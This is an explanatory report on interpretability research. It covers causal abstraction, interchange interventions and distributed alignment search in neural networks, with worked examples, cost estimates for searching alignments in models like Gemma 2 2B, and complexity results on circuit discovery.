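# The cost of searching for alignments between high-level algorithms and deep networks

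## What it means to align an algorithm with a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers often propose an algorithm, a short procedure with named intermediate steps, and claim that the network carries it out. To test the claim, they have to find the part of the network that carries out each step. There are a great many places to check, and many methods require a round of training for each one.

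Researchers can read every number inside a network, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the weights, the activation functions and the vectors passing between them account for everything a model does. But people can't understand much from those facts alone. The paper draws a comparison with cognitive science, where researchers can study a mind as biochemistry, as a record of inputs and outputs, or at a level in between, which the vision researcher David Marr called the algorithmic level. It is easy to invent a plausible algorithmic explanation of how a network does a task, but harder to show that the explanation is true of that network.

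Different algorithms can give the same answers, so correct answers don't show which algorithm a network uses. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. The network might add the first two and then add the third, or it might add the last two and then add the first. Both procedures return the same sum for every input, such as 9 for [1, 3, 5] and 15 for [4, 5, 6], so inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish them.

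Overwriting the intermediate sum distinguishes the two orders of addition. Suppose that while the network processes [1, 3, 5], someone replaces its intermediate sum with the one it computes for [4, 5, 6]. If the network adds the first two numbers first, 9 replaces 4 and the output is 9 + 5 = 14. If it adds the last two first, 11 replaces 8 and the output is 1 + 11 = 12.

### Causal models and interchange interventions

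A causal model consists of a set of variables, the possible values of each, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable from the others. The adding procedure is a causal model with three inputs, one intermediate variable and one output. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a chosen fixed value and recomputing everything that depends on it. The high-level model is the algorithm that a researcher proposes as an explanation, written as a causal model.

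The network is also a causal model, but a much larger one. Its variables are its activations, the individual numbers it computes. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Its layers update these lists in turn, each adding its results to what is already there. A site is a location in the network, given by a layer and one or more token positions, that identifies a specific block of activations.

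In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, the researcher runs a model on a base input while replacing some of its variables with the values they take on a source input. This can serve as a test because the same operation makes sense on both the high-level model and the network. The high-level model's result is known in advance because someone wrote the model down, but the researcher has to run the network to find its result.

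Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, apply the test to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, using calendar questions. The base question might be which month is two months after April, and the source question which month is six months after October. If some part of the residual stream carries the month named in the question, then copying that part from the source run into the base run should make the model answer December (two months after October), which is not the correct answer to either question.

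### Alignments and how to score them

An alignment specifies which part of the network should change when a high-level variable changes. It assigns each high-level variable to a part of the network's activations and translates those activations into the variable's values. The task defines this translation for inputs and outputs. For the intermediate variables, Geiger and colleagues construct it by running the algorithm and the network on the same inputs and pairing the network's activations with the variables' values. If the same activations occur with two different values of a variable, the alignment fails at this step.

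Write $L$ for the network, $H$ for the high-level model and $\tau$ for the translation. The high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network under the alignment when, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some aligned activations $I$ to values $i$,

$$\tau(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x)).$$

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same thing as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

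Trained networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is just accuracy on the task. IIA measures something more only when the two inputs differ, so the score depends on which pairs the researcher samples.

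### A network that computes "and"

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is logical conjunction, which takes two inputs that are each true (1) or false (0) and returns true only if both are true. The high-level model copies the first input into a variable $V_1$ and the second into $V_2$, then outputs "$V_1$ and $V_2$".

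The network has two hidden neurons and no activation function. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, add up the two results and subtract 1.8:

$$H_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \quad H_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ, \quad O = H_1 + H_2 - 1.8.$$

A positive output $O$ means true. On the four possible inputs the network computes these values:

| Input | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $O$ | Answer |
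|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | false |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

So the network is right every time. The obvious alignment pairs $V_1$ with neuron $H_1$ and $V_2$ with $H_2$. It looks good at first because just reading $H_1$, which is above 0.5 exactly when the first input is true, is enough to recover that input without error.

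With [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source, swapping the first variable makes $V_1$ true in the high-level model. $V_2$ was already true, so the output should be true. In the network, the same swap sets $H_1$ to its source value of 0.60 and leaves $H_2$ at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means false. The outputs differ, so under this alignment the algorithm is not an exact abstraction of the network.

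The table shows that a true first input adds 0.94 to $H_1$ and 0.34 to $H_2$. Swapping only $H_1$ transfers the 0.94 but not the 0.34, so the network reaches −0.26 instead of the 0.08 it needed. $H_1$ holds enough information to identify the first input but doesn't carry all of that input's effect on the answer. Reading activations alone would miss this, which is why it is necessary to intervene on them too.

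Geiger and colleagues then rotate the pair $[H_1, H_2]$ back by 20 degrees to get two new coordinates, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Because the network is linear, this exactly cancels the rotation applied by the weights, so $Y_1$ equals the first input and $Y_2$ the second. They then repeat the same swap on $Y_1$. The base has coordinates [0, 1] and the source [1, 1], so after the swap the base has [1, 1]. Rotating forward again puts 0.60 and 1.28 into the two neurons. The output is 0.08, which means true, matching the algorithm's answer. With $V_1$ aligned to $Y_1$ and $V_2$ to $Y_2$, IIA is 100%.

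$Y_1$ is a direction in the space of activations rather than a single neuron. In larger networks a variable may need several directions, which together span a subspace. The size of the subspace is the number of independent directions in it. The rotation changes coordinates so that a chosen set of them describes the subspace. A distributed interchange intervention rotates the activations from both runs, swaps the chosen coordinates, and rotates back.

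### Why there has to be a search

The network has four inputs, which give sixteen pairs of base and source, and we can score each alignment for the variable $V_1$ on all sixteen. Swapping $H_1$ gives the wrong answer on only one pair, so its IIA is 15 out of 16, or 94%. An intervention that did nothing would score 75%, because the algorithm predicts no change to the base's answer in twelve of the pairs. Of the four swaps that should flip the answer, swapping $H_1$ gets three right. Assigning $V_1$ to the other neuron, $H_2$, gives 11 out of 16, or 69%, which is worse than doing nothing. Swapping $Y_1$ gives the right answer on all sixteen pairs.

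The network and the algorithm were the same throughout, and only the alignment changed, so a low score counts only against the alignment tested. A single alignment with perfect IIA is enough to meet the definition of abstraction, but rejecting an algorithm outright would require showing that no alignment works, and no experiment tries them all. In practice, "the network does not implement this algorithm" means that researchers found no working alignment among those they tested.

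An exhaustive search can still miss a valid alignment if it covers the wrong set of candidates. Two neurons and two variables allow only two one-to-one pairings, and both fail, so a complete search over single neurons would have rejected an algorithm that the network does implement by the definition above. Earlier work on causal abstraction searched this way, by brute force through hand-picked groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues object to the amount of computation this takes and to the assumption that each variable has its own neurons.

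### What distributed alignment search learns, and what it leaves open

Their replacement is distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the rotation by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains networks in the first place. Suppose the variable $V$ should sit in a subspace of size $k$ at some site. Let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are the directions of that subspace, each of length one and all at right angles. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations at the site on the base and the source, then the swap replaces $h_b$ with

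$$h = h_b + R(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b).$$

The term in brackets is the difference between source and base along the chosen directions. Everything at right angles to them keeps its base value. With $N$ for the network and $A$ for the high-level model, the training objective, in the compact notation of Feucht and colleagues, is

$$\min_R \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(N_{R \leftarrow N(s)}(b),\; A_{V \leftarrow A(s)}(b)\big).$$

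For each pair of base and source, the first term is the network's output on the base after the matching swap in the subspace $R$. The second is the algorithm's answer on the base when $V$ is set to its source value. Cross-entropy measures how little probability the network puts on the algorithm's answer, and training adjusts $R$ to minimize the total. Only the parameters of the alignment change, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also stresses, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

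IIA would make a poor training target because it changes only when an answer flips, whereas the network's output changes smoothly. In the conjunction example, the failed swap gave an output of −0.26 with no rotation. Rotating back by 10 degrees brings the output to −0.06, which is still wrong but a smaller error, and rotating back by 20 degrees brings it to 0.08, which is correct. Gradient descent can follow that slope without anyone knowing beforehand that the weights contain a 20-degree angle.

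Gradient descent learns only the rotation, though. Geiger and colleagues list two discrete hyperparameters that the researcher must set before training starts, which are the group of activations to rotate (the site, in this report's terms) and the number of dimensions to give each variable (the subspace size). Gradient descent can't adjust these because there are no intermediate values between one layer and the next, or between three dimensions and four. The problem didn't show up in the conjunction network because it has one hidden layer and each variable needs one direction.

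The problem is clear in language models. Laird's course note *Distributed Alignment Search* (2024) describes finding the subspace size by exhaustive search, separately for every variable, and calls this very arduous for larger representations. Work from 2026 still does much of the search by hand. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over the size. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) avoids searching over the size by fixing it at one direction, but trains an intervention at every layer and every position in its sentence templates.

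The calendar study shows how much the result can depend on the site. At the last token position of the question, Feucht and colleagues could swap the input month with close to 100% IIA just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, the part of the layer that transforms each position's activations separately. Just after that block, IIA was about 80 points lower, apparently because the model had by then begun to combine the month with the offset. Someone who had trained only at the later site could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that no subspace carries the month.

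Feucht and colleagues found it because they trained rotations after every attention and feed-forward step. Based on earlier intervention experiments, they searched only the last token position, and they tried every subspace size from 1 to 8 for months and weekdays and from 1 to 16 for hours and plain addition. The best size was usually the largest they tried, so the sweep doesn't show where extra directions stop helping, although an IIA near 100% leaves little room for improvement. Each combination of site and size in a sweep like this needs its own rotation.

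## How many candidates there are and what each one costs

For the month in the calendar questions, that sweep requires 512 rotations, one for each of eight subspace sizes at each of 64 sites (two in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers). Covering every position of a 20-token question, instead of just the last, would take 20 times as many, and finding the best pair of places for two variables together would take far more than that.

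### Counting the candidates

A candidate is one choice of layer, token position and subspace size for a variable. A network with $L$ layers that reads $T$ tokens has $L \cdot T$ single-position sites. Trying $K$ subspace sizes at every site gives $L \cdot T \cdot K$ candidates for one variable. If the researcher intervenes after each half of every layer, as in the calendar study, $L$ counts half-layers.

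A rotation trained for one candidate normally won't work for another. One that works at layer 10 may fail at layer 11, where the same information can lie in different directions. Changing only the number of directions also means training again, because DAS doesn't rank the directions it learns, so the first four of eight may not be the best four.

A separate search finds the best candidate for each variable on its own, so the costs add. With $m$ variables it takes

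$$m \cdot L \cdot T \cdot K$$

trained rotations. A search that trains and scores every candidate in a stated grid is a full sweep. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, ran full sweeps as a baseline for a faster method, and two of them are small enough to count by hand. In a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, they looked for two variables at 3 layers and 16 sizes, which makes 2 × 3 × 16 = 96 rotations. In a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, they looked for three carry digits of a binary addition at 4 time steps and 5 sizes, which makes 60.

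The researcher decides how large $K$ is. A representation 2,304 numbers wide allows 2,304 sizes, while a list of powers of two has 12. Sweeping the shorter list takes 1/192 as much computation but leaves most sizes untested.

A joint search scores combinations of candidates for several variables together. Each of the $m$ variables has $L \cdot T \cdot K$ candidates, so the number of combinations is

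$$(L \cdot T \cdot K)^m.$$

With 260 candidates per variable, searching for two variables separately takes 520 trainings, while a joint search has 67,600 combinations to cover. Adding a third variable raises these numbers to 780 trainings and 17.6 million combinations.

The algorithm itself can rule some of these out. Suppose it computes $V_2$ from $V_1$. Swapping $V_1$ should then change $V_2$, and a swap at one layer can only affect later layers, so $V_1$ has to sit in an earlier layer than $V_2$. If the variables form a chain in which each depends on the one before, any choice of $m$ different layers settles which variable goes where. That leaves

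$$\binom{L}{m} (T \cdot K)^m$$

combinations. For 26 layers and two variables there are 325 pairs of layers instead of 676, so the order saves about half. For five variables there are 65,780 sets of layers instead of about 11.9 million, a much bigger saving. The factor $(T \cdot K)^m$ stays the same, however, and the argument only works for chains. The two variables in the conjunction example don't depend on each other, so either could come first or both could share a layer.

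All of these formulas are for variables that each occupy a single position, but a network might spread a variable over several tokens. Allowing any non-empty set of positions replaces $T$ with $2^T - 1$, which is 1,048,575 for 20 tokens. Allowing only unbroken runs of tokens reduces this to $T(T+1)/2$, or 210 for 20 tokens, but the search will then miss a variable that the network stores in two places far apart.

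### When a separate search is enough

If a claim concerns one variable at a time, searching for each variable separately is enough. To show that some subspace carries the month, a researcher only has to find that subspace, regardless of where the offset is.

It is a stronger claim that the network carries out an algorithm with several intermediate variables. The definition of abstraction covers interventions that set more than one variable, so the test should include swaps that take each variable from a different source. Geiger and colleagues define such a swap by dividing the activations at a site into subspaces at right angles to one another, one for each variable and one for everything else. With two variables and two sources, the new activations are

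$$h = P_0 h_b + P_1 h_{s_1} + P_2 h_{s_2}.$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ pick out the parts of the activations that lie in the two variables' subspaces, and $P_0$ picks out the rest, which keeps its base value. Every direction takes its value from exactly one of the three runs.

Separate searches for $V_1$ and $V_2$ may return subspaces that share a direction. The swap for $V_1$ then sets that direction to its value in the first source, while the swap for $V_2$ sets it to its value in the second. If the two values differ, the direction can't take both. Each swap can still work perfectly alone, so single-source tests won't reveal the conflict.

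A constructed network makes this concrete. It computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" from four hidden values, two of which are copies of the same sum:

$$h_1 = x_1, \quad h_2 = x_2, \quad h_3 = h_4 = x_1 + x_2, \quad O = 2h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4 - 5.5.$$

A positive $O$ again means true. The output is 2.5 when both inputs are true and negative otherwise, so the network is always right. The high-level model is the same as before, with $V_1$ and $V_2$ holding the two inputs.

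If we assign $V_1$ to the pair $\{h_1, h_3\}$ and swap only that pair, a source $[s_1, s_2]$ and a base $[b_1, b_2]$ give the output $3s_1 + 3b_2 + s_2 + b_1 - 5.5$. This is at least 0.5 when $s_1$ and $b_2$ are both 1 and at most −0.5 otherwise, so IIA is 100%. By symmetry, assigning $V_2$ to $\{h_2, h_3\}$ also gives 100%.

Suppose we swap both variables into the base [0, 0], taking $V_1$ from [1, 0] and $V_2$ from [1, 1]. Both variables become true, so the algorithm outputs true. The first swap sets $h_3$ to 1 and the second sets it to 2. The network outputs −0.5 when $h_3$ is 1 and 0.5 when it is 2, so its answer depends on which swap the code applies last. If the second source is [0, 1] instead, both swaps set $h_3$ to 1 and the output is −0.5, which is wrong in either order.

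Keeping $V_1$ at $\{h_1, h_3\}$ and moving $V_2$ to $\{h_2, h_4\}$ produces an alignment that gives the right answer for every base and every pair of sources. A separate search for $V_2$ gives no basis for choosing $\{h_2, h_4\}$ over $\{h_2, h_3\}$, because both score 100% when $V_2$ is the only variable swapped.

Before running a joint search, it makes sense to score the best subspaces from the separate searches on two-source swaps, which requires no training. If they pass, no joint search is needed. If they fail, the researcher can fix the subspace for $V_1$ and train $V_2$ only on directions at right angles to it. The total compute is still the sum of the two searches, but this method can miss a good combination in which $V_1$ uses its second-best subspace and leaves free the directions $V_2$ needs.

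Geiger and colleagues avoid overlap by training one rotation for all the variables at a site and giving each variable its own block of the rotated coordinates. During training, they randomly mix swaps of one variable with swaps of two. There are only $L \cdot T \cdot K$ candidates if all the variables have the same size, or $L \cdot T \cdot K^m$ if the sizes can differ. However, this method requires all the variables to be at the same site.

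Subspaces at different token positions in the same layer can't overlap, since they consist of different activations. Subspaces in different layers can interfere with each other, because the effect of a swap at layer 10 carries into later layers, where a swap at layer 15 can overwrite part of it. Separate winners in different layers therefore need the two-source test too.

### What one candidate costs

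At each training step, DAS processes a batch of base-source pairs, and every pair requires a forward pass on the source, a forward pass on the base with the swap in place, and a backward pass to work out how the rotation should change. With $S$ steps and $B$ pairs in each batch, the cost is roughly

$$S \cdot B \cdot (F_{\text{source}} + F_{\text{base}} + G),$$

where the two $F$ terms are the costs of the forward passes and $G$ is the cost of the backward pass.

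Only the base run has to cover all $L$ layers of the network. For a site at layer $\ell$, the source run can stop at layer $\ell$, since the swap needs nothing above it. The backward pass starts at the output and can also stop at layer $\ell$, so it covers $L - \ell$ layers. Because the network's weights stay fixed, going backward through a layer takes about as much compute as going forward through it. Each pair therefore takes about $\ell + L + (L - \ell) = 2L$ layer-passes, wherever the site is.

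Storing activations can reduce this computation. The base and source activations at the site don't depend on the rotation, so a program can compute them once and reuse them at every step. Each pair then takes about $2(L - \ell)$ layer-passes per step, which averages about $L$ over all layers. This halves the computation for a sweep but uses more memory, and the computation still grows in proportion to depth.

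The amount of training data varies a lot between studies. For one algorithm in BERT, an older language model, Geiger and colleagues trained on 24,000 examples for five epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 64. That is 1,875 steps and 120,000 examples, counting repeats. Chang and colleagues trained each candidate in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on 200 pairs for at most 100 epochs, or 20,000 pairs counting repeats. Training runs can also give different results depending on the random starting rotation. Geiger and colleagues report the best of three starts, which triples the amount of training for every candidate.

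As networks grow, the time needed to test each candidate can rise much faster than the number of candidates. The 96-rotation sweep mentioned above took Chang and colleagues 184 seconds on a laptop, or about 1.9 seconds per rotation. Their full sweep in Gemma 2 2B had 520 rotations and took 509.6 minutes on data-center A40 GPUs, or about 59 seconds per rotation. It had 5.4 times as many rotations, and each took about 31 times as long despite the stronger hardware.

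#### The size of the rotation

A rotation of one site's activations is a $d \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the width of the representation. The swap only uses the $k$ columns that describe the chosen subspace, so a low-rank version stores just a $d \times k$ matrix. If a variable can be distributed over all $T$ positions at once, a full rotation has to mix all their activations together, and the matrix becomes $(T \cdot d) \times (T \cdot d)$. These are the counts for a width of 2,304, with 32 directions in the low-rank versions:

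| Rotation | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One position, full | 2,304 × 2,304 | 5.3 million |
| One position, low-rank | 2,304 × 32 | 74,000 |
| 20 positions, full | 46,080 × 46,080 | 2.1 billion |
| 20 positions, low-rank | 46,080 × 32 | 1.5 million |

A full rotation over 20 positions has about as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B itself. All of them have to be stored, and the matrix's columns also have to stay at right angles during training. For a full matrix, the standard ways of ensuring this take a number of operations that grows with the cube of its width. For this rotation, that is about $10^{14}$ operations per step, roughly as many as a thousand forward passes of a two-billion-parameter model on a 20-token input.

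Geiger and colleagues ran into this limit even in BERT, which is only 768 numbers wide. They say the size of the rotation matrix prevented them from searching across all tokens, so they searched only the special token that BERT uses for its final classification. Their results therefore don't show whether the other tokens also carry the variables.

The low-rank version removes most of this burden, but it doesn't make a sweep over single positions much faster, because every training step still needs the same passes through the network, and those usually take more compute than the rotation.

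#### Depth counts twice

Adding layers to a network makes a sweep more expensive in two ways. There are more candidates, because each new layer is another place to look, and each candidate costs more, because every pass goes through more layers. With the width, the prompts and the list of sizes held fixed, the cost of a full sweep grows roughly as

$$m \cdot T \cdot K \cdot L^2.$$

Doubling the depth therefore quadruples the search time, so the 8.5-hour sweep in Gemma 2 2B would take about 34 hours in a network with 52 layers of the same width. The time for the joint search grows faster, as $L^{m+1}$. Longer prompts slow a sweep over all positions in two ways, by adding positions to search and by making each pass longer.

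### An estimate for a 26-layer model

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and the measured sweep covered two variables and ten sizes at the last token position only. The time of 0.98 minutes per candidate includes both training and scoring. Multiplying it by the number of candidates from the counting formulas gives the table below. Chang and colleagues ran the separate search at one position. All the other entries are calculated, and the 20 positions are an assumption for illustration.

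| Search | Trainings, 1 position | Time | Trainings, 20 positions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 520 | 8.5 hours | 10,400 | 7 days |
| Joint, second variable in a later layer | 32,500 | 22 days | 13 million | 24 years |
| Joint, any layers | 67,600 | 46 days | 27 million | 50 years |

These times assume that the training runs happen one after another on a single GPU. The runs don't depend on each other, so a laboratory with 1,000 GPUs could finish the 50-year search in about 18 days, though it would use the same number of GPU-hours.

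The joint rows use the same compute estimate for training two variables together as for training one. That estimate is probably too low, because a two-source swap needs an extra forward pass for the second source and there are two subspaces to learn.

A researcher could avoid retraining every combination by training the 10,400 rotations once, storing them, and scoring all 27 million pairs using forward passes alone. Scoring a pair on 200 examples takes around a hundredth of the computation of a full 100-epoch training run, which would reduce the 50 years to about six months. But because the stored rotations are trained separately, nothing in their training prevents them from interfering with each other. A pair of sites could therefore score badly even though joint training would have found two compatible subspaces there.

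Allowing a variable to spread over several tokens makes even a separate search slow. Trying all 1,048,575 sets of positions takes 545 million trainings, or about 1,000 years. Trying only unbroken runs of tokens reduces this to 109,200 trainings, or about 74 days. Both estimates use the training time for a single position, so they leave out the extra time needed for larger rotations.

### What complexity theory proves about a related problem

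These estimates assume that the researcher works through the whole grid. A better method might skip most of it, and researchers use computational complexity theory to study how much work any method could save. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) apply this theory to the search for circuits. They define a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons with the connections among them. One of their problems is to find, for a given network, input and number $u$, a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that produces the network's output on that input without the other neurons.

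Many versions of this problem are provably NP-hard. An efficient method for any one of them, meaning one whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the network, would also give efficient methods for a large family of famous problems that have no known efficient solution. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Some other circuit problems belong to a level that theorists believe is harder still, where a typical question is whether some choice works against every possible challenge. One example is asking whether there is a circuit that matches the network on every possible input.

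Hard problems are sometimes manageable when the part of the running time that grows explosively depends only on a quantity that stays small in practice. Adolfi and colleagues test whether limiting features of the network and the circuit, including the number of layers, makes the problems manageable in this way. Many remain hard, so a shallow network isn't necessarily easy to analyze. For many of the problems, they also rule out efficient approximation methods that come within a fixed distance of the best answer, and several kinds of efficient method that are allowed to fail occasionally.

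Less demanding kinds of circuit are easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues give efficient algorithms for finding quasi-minimal circuits, which reproduce the network's behavior and contain at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, but may also contain neurons that do nothing useful. The whole network reproduces its own behavior and an empty one normally doesn't, so removing neurons one by one must eventually break the behavior. The neurons present just before that happens form a quasi-minimal circuit. Finding the smallest circuit could mean comparing an enormous number of subsets, since there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32.

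These theorems are about circuits, so none of them applies directly to DAS, which searches for alignments. An alignment can use any directions in the activations, not just whole neurons, and it has to make the network's answers under intervention match those of a separate algorithm, whereas a circuit has to reproduce what the network already does. Adolfi and colleagues also study patched circuits, sets of neurons whose replacement changes the output in a desired way. These are closer to interchange interventions but still involve no high-level model. The proofs are also about multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention, although transformers contain them as components.

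Worst-case hardness doesn't determine how much computation a typical search needs either. If the standard belief is right, every efficient method fails on some networks, but those may not include trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because researchers know too little about these problems to assume anything more favorable. They also cite experiments in which existing methods disagree with each other or find circuits that don't reproduce the behavior, and suggest that real problems are at least as hard as the theory indicates. That evidence is weaker than the proofs, because a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

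The grid searches in this section are slow simply because the grids are large. For a fixed number of variables and one position per variable, $(L \cdot T \cdot K)^m$ is polynomial in the depth and the length of the input, so complexity theorists would count the search as efficient even when it takes 50 years. It stays polynomial because DAS doesn't search exhaustively within a site, so the rotation it finds there may not be the best one. The search time becomes exponential when the number of variables grows, or when a variable can occupy any set of tokens.

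## Learning a subspace in a small equality network and in BERT

Before DAS, researchers kept the search small by choosing in advance which places to check. Geiger, Lu and colleagues searched BERT this way in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), without training any interventions.

### Searching a hand-written list

The task was natural language inference, in which the network classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". Every sentence followed one template, with slots for quantifiers, adjectives, nouns, negation, an adverb and a verb. Padding tokens filled the empty slots, so each position held the same kind of word in every example.

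The high-level model was a tree that computes how each word in the premise relates to the matching word in the hypothesis, combines these relations into relations between phrases, and ends with the relation between the whole sentences. If the object is "odd idea" in the premise and "idea" in the hypothesis, the variable for the object noun phrase records that the first is more specific than the second. The tree has 14 intermediate variables. Geiger and colleagues tested them one at a time, each in a reduced model with no other intermediate variable. Because each variable had a separate search, the results couldn't show that BERT carries out the whole tree.

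For each variable, they checked some or all of the words that the variable depends on, plus the special tokens that BERT adds at the start of the input and after each sentence. For the object noun phrase, the words were the two adjectives and the two nouns. They checked these tokens in 11 of BERT's 12 layers, leaving out the last one, where only the classification token can affect the answer. Each swap replaced the whole 768-number vector at one token, so they didn't have to choose a subspace size or learn a rotation.

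The search still took a long time because it required so many swaps. Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples and used every ordered pair as base and source, which makes a million swaps per site. According to the appendix of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, each combination of variable and layer took 1.15 hours on average with one GPU. The 154 combinations therefore took about 177 hours, or about a week.

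Geiger and colleagues say that testing every location would be intractable. That is true only if a variable can occupy any group of neurons, because a single 768-number vector contains about $10^{231}$ groups. Checking every token separately would have taken roughly five times as long as checking the lists, or around 40 days, since each input has 27 tokens and the lists had about five per variable.

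They used a stricter score than IIA. They drew a graph with the 1,000 examples as points and joined two examples if swaps in both directions gave the predicted answers. Then they looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair is joined and at least one swap changes the answer. Within such a set, the reduced model is an exact abstraction of the network.

The best result was a set of 383 examples for the object noun phrase, at the fourth layer above the premise's object adjective. Those examples account for about 147,000 of the million ordered pairs, so at least 15% of the swaps worked, and the true rate could be much higher. Negation came second with 214 examples, and the subject noun came last with 55. In an LSTM, an older kind of network that got 46% of the test questions right compared with BERT's 88.5%, no variable had a set larger than 25 examples.

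Geiger and colleagues also tried variables that depend on slightly different words. All of them did worse than the object noun phrase, though some only slightly. Adding the premise's subject noun reduced the set from 383 examples to 372, a small difference in a sample of 1,000.

BERT's training also made this result more likely. The training data included pairs of phrases labeled with the tree's intermediate relations, and without these pairs test accuracy fell to 54.5%. So training had directly rewarded BERT for computing the variables targeted by the later search.

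The low scores are hard to interpret. BERT might not compute the relation between the subject nouns, or it might store the relation at a token that wasn't on the list. The relation might also share a vector with other information, so swapping the whole vector would change too much. Probes, small classifiers that read a variable from the activations, wouldn't have shortened the list. They detected the object noun-phrase relation at nearly every site, but interventions showed that it affected the answer at only a few.

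### Two equality relations in a small network

DAS can find variables that share a vector, because it swaps only some of the directions at a site. Geiger and colleagues tested it on two tasks, starting with one called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and the answer is

$$(w = x) = (y = z).$$

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false.

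Each object is a random list of numbers. The network takes the four lists side by side as input and passes them through three layers, each of which sets negative values to zero. One version has 16 neurons in each layer and another has 32. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network was correct on every test question, including those about objects that weren't in its training data.

The high-level model computes $V_1$, which records whether $w = x$, and $V_2$, which records whether $y = z$, and then checks whether the two are equal. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (D, E, F, F). The base's left pair matches and its right pair doesn't, so its answer is false. Replacing the base's $V_1$ with the source's makes the left pair count as non-matching too, so the answer should change to true.

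Geiger and colleagues trained DAS on 640,000 such examples, with the same number of directions for each variable. The table gives the IIA for the two variables together, and the DAS rows show the best of three runs. The labels were balanced, so guessing would score about 0.50.

| Method | Neurons per layer | Directions per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
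| DAS | 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DAS | 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| DAS | 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| DAS | 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| DAS | 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Brute force over neurons | | | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Closest neuron-aligned version | | | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

DAS found both variables at layer 1 but not at the later layers, probably because the network has already begun to compare the two relations by then. The perfect score came from using eight directions per variable in a layer of 16 neurons. The two subspaces then fill the whole layer, so DAS is dividing the layer in two rather than picking out a small part of it. With only one direction per variable, the score was still 0.88.

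These are scores on the training pairs, but memorization can't explain them. A rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 independent angles, far too few to store the answers to 640,000 examples. DAS also failed to raise IIA above chance in small untrained networks.

#### The two neuron-aligned baselines

The brute-force baseline requires no training. It assigns each variable a window of neighboring neurons, slides the windows along the layer, and keeps the position with the highest IIA. But the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, since reordering them together with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. There is no reason for a variable to occupy neighboring neurons, so the windows are a small, arbitrary sample of the possible groups of neurons.

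The other baseline starts from the rotation that DAS learned. It finds the largest entry in the rotation matrix, pairs the corresponding neuron and coordinate, removes both, and repeats until every neuron is paired. This gives an alignment that uses whole neurons but stays close to the learned one. It scores 0.73, higher than the 0.60 from brute force, so the sliding windows missed at least one better group of neurons. A score of 0.73 may not be the best possible, because the procedure never changes an earlier pairing.

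A complete search of this kind would have been practical in the 16-neuron network. There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 neurons into two groups of eight, so scoring all of them at about a second each would take about 3.5 hours per layer. Geiger and colleagues report only the windows, so some of the gap between 1.00 and 0.60 comes from a weak baseline, and the table doesn't show how much.

#### Testing other explanations

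Other high-level models solve the task. One has a single intermediate variable for the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. DAS did not score above 0.55 for that variable at any layer.

A subspace that seems to hold the relation $w = x$ might instead hold the two objects themselves. Copying both objects from the source would also copy whether they match, so the swap would work either way. To check this, Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation for the left equality and trained a second rotation inside its subspace, looking for the first object's identity in half of the directions. IIA was 0.50 or 0.51, no better than chance. The network therefore appears to compute the relation by layer 1 rather than just carry the objects forward.

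#### Where DAS missed a better subspace

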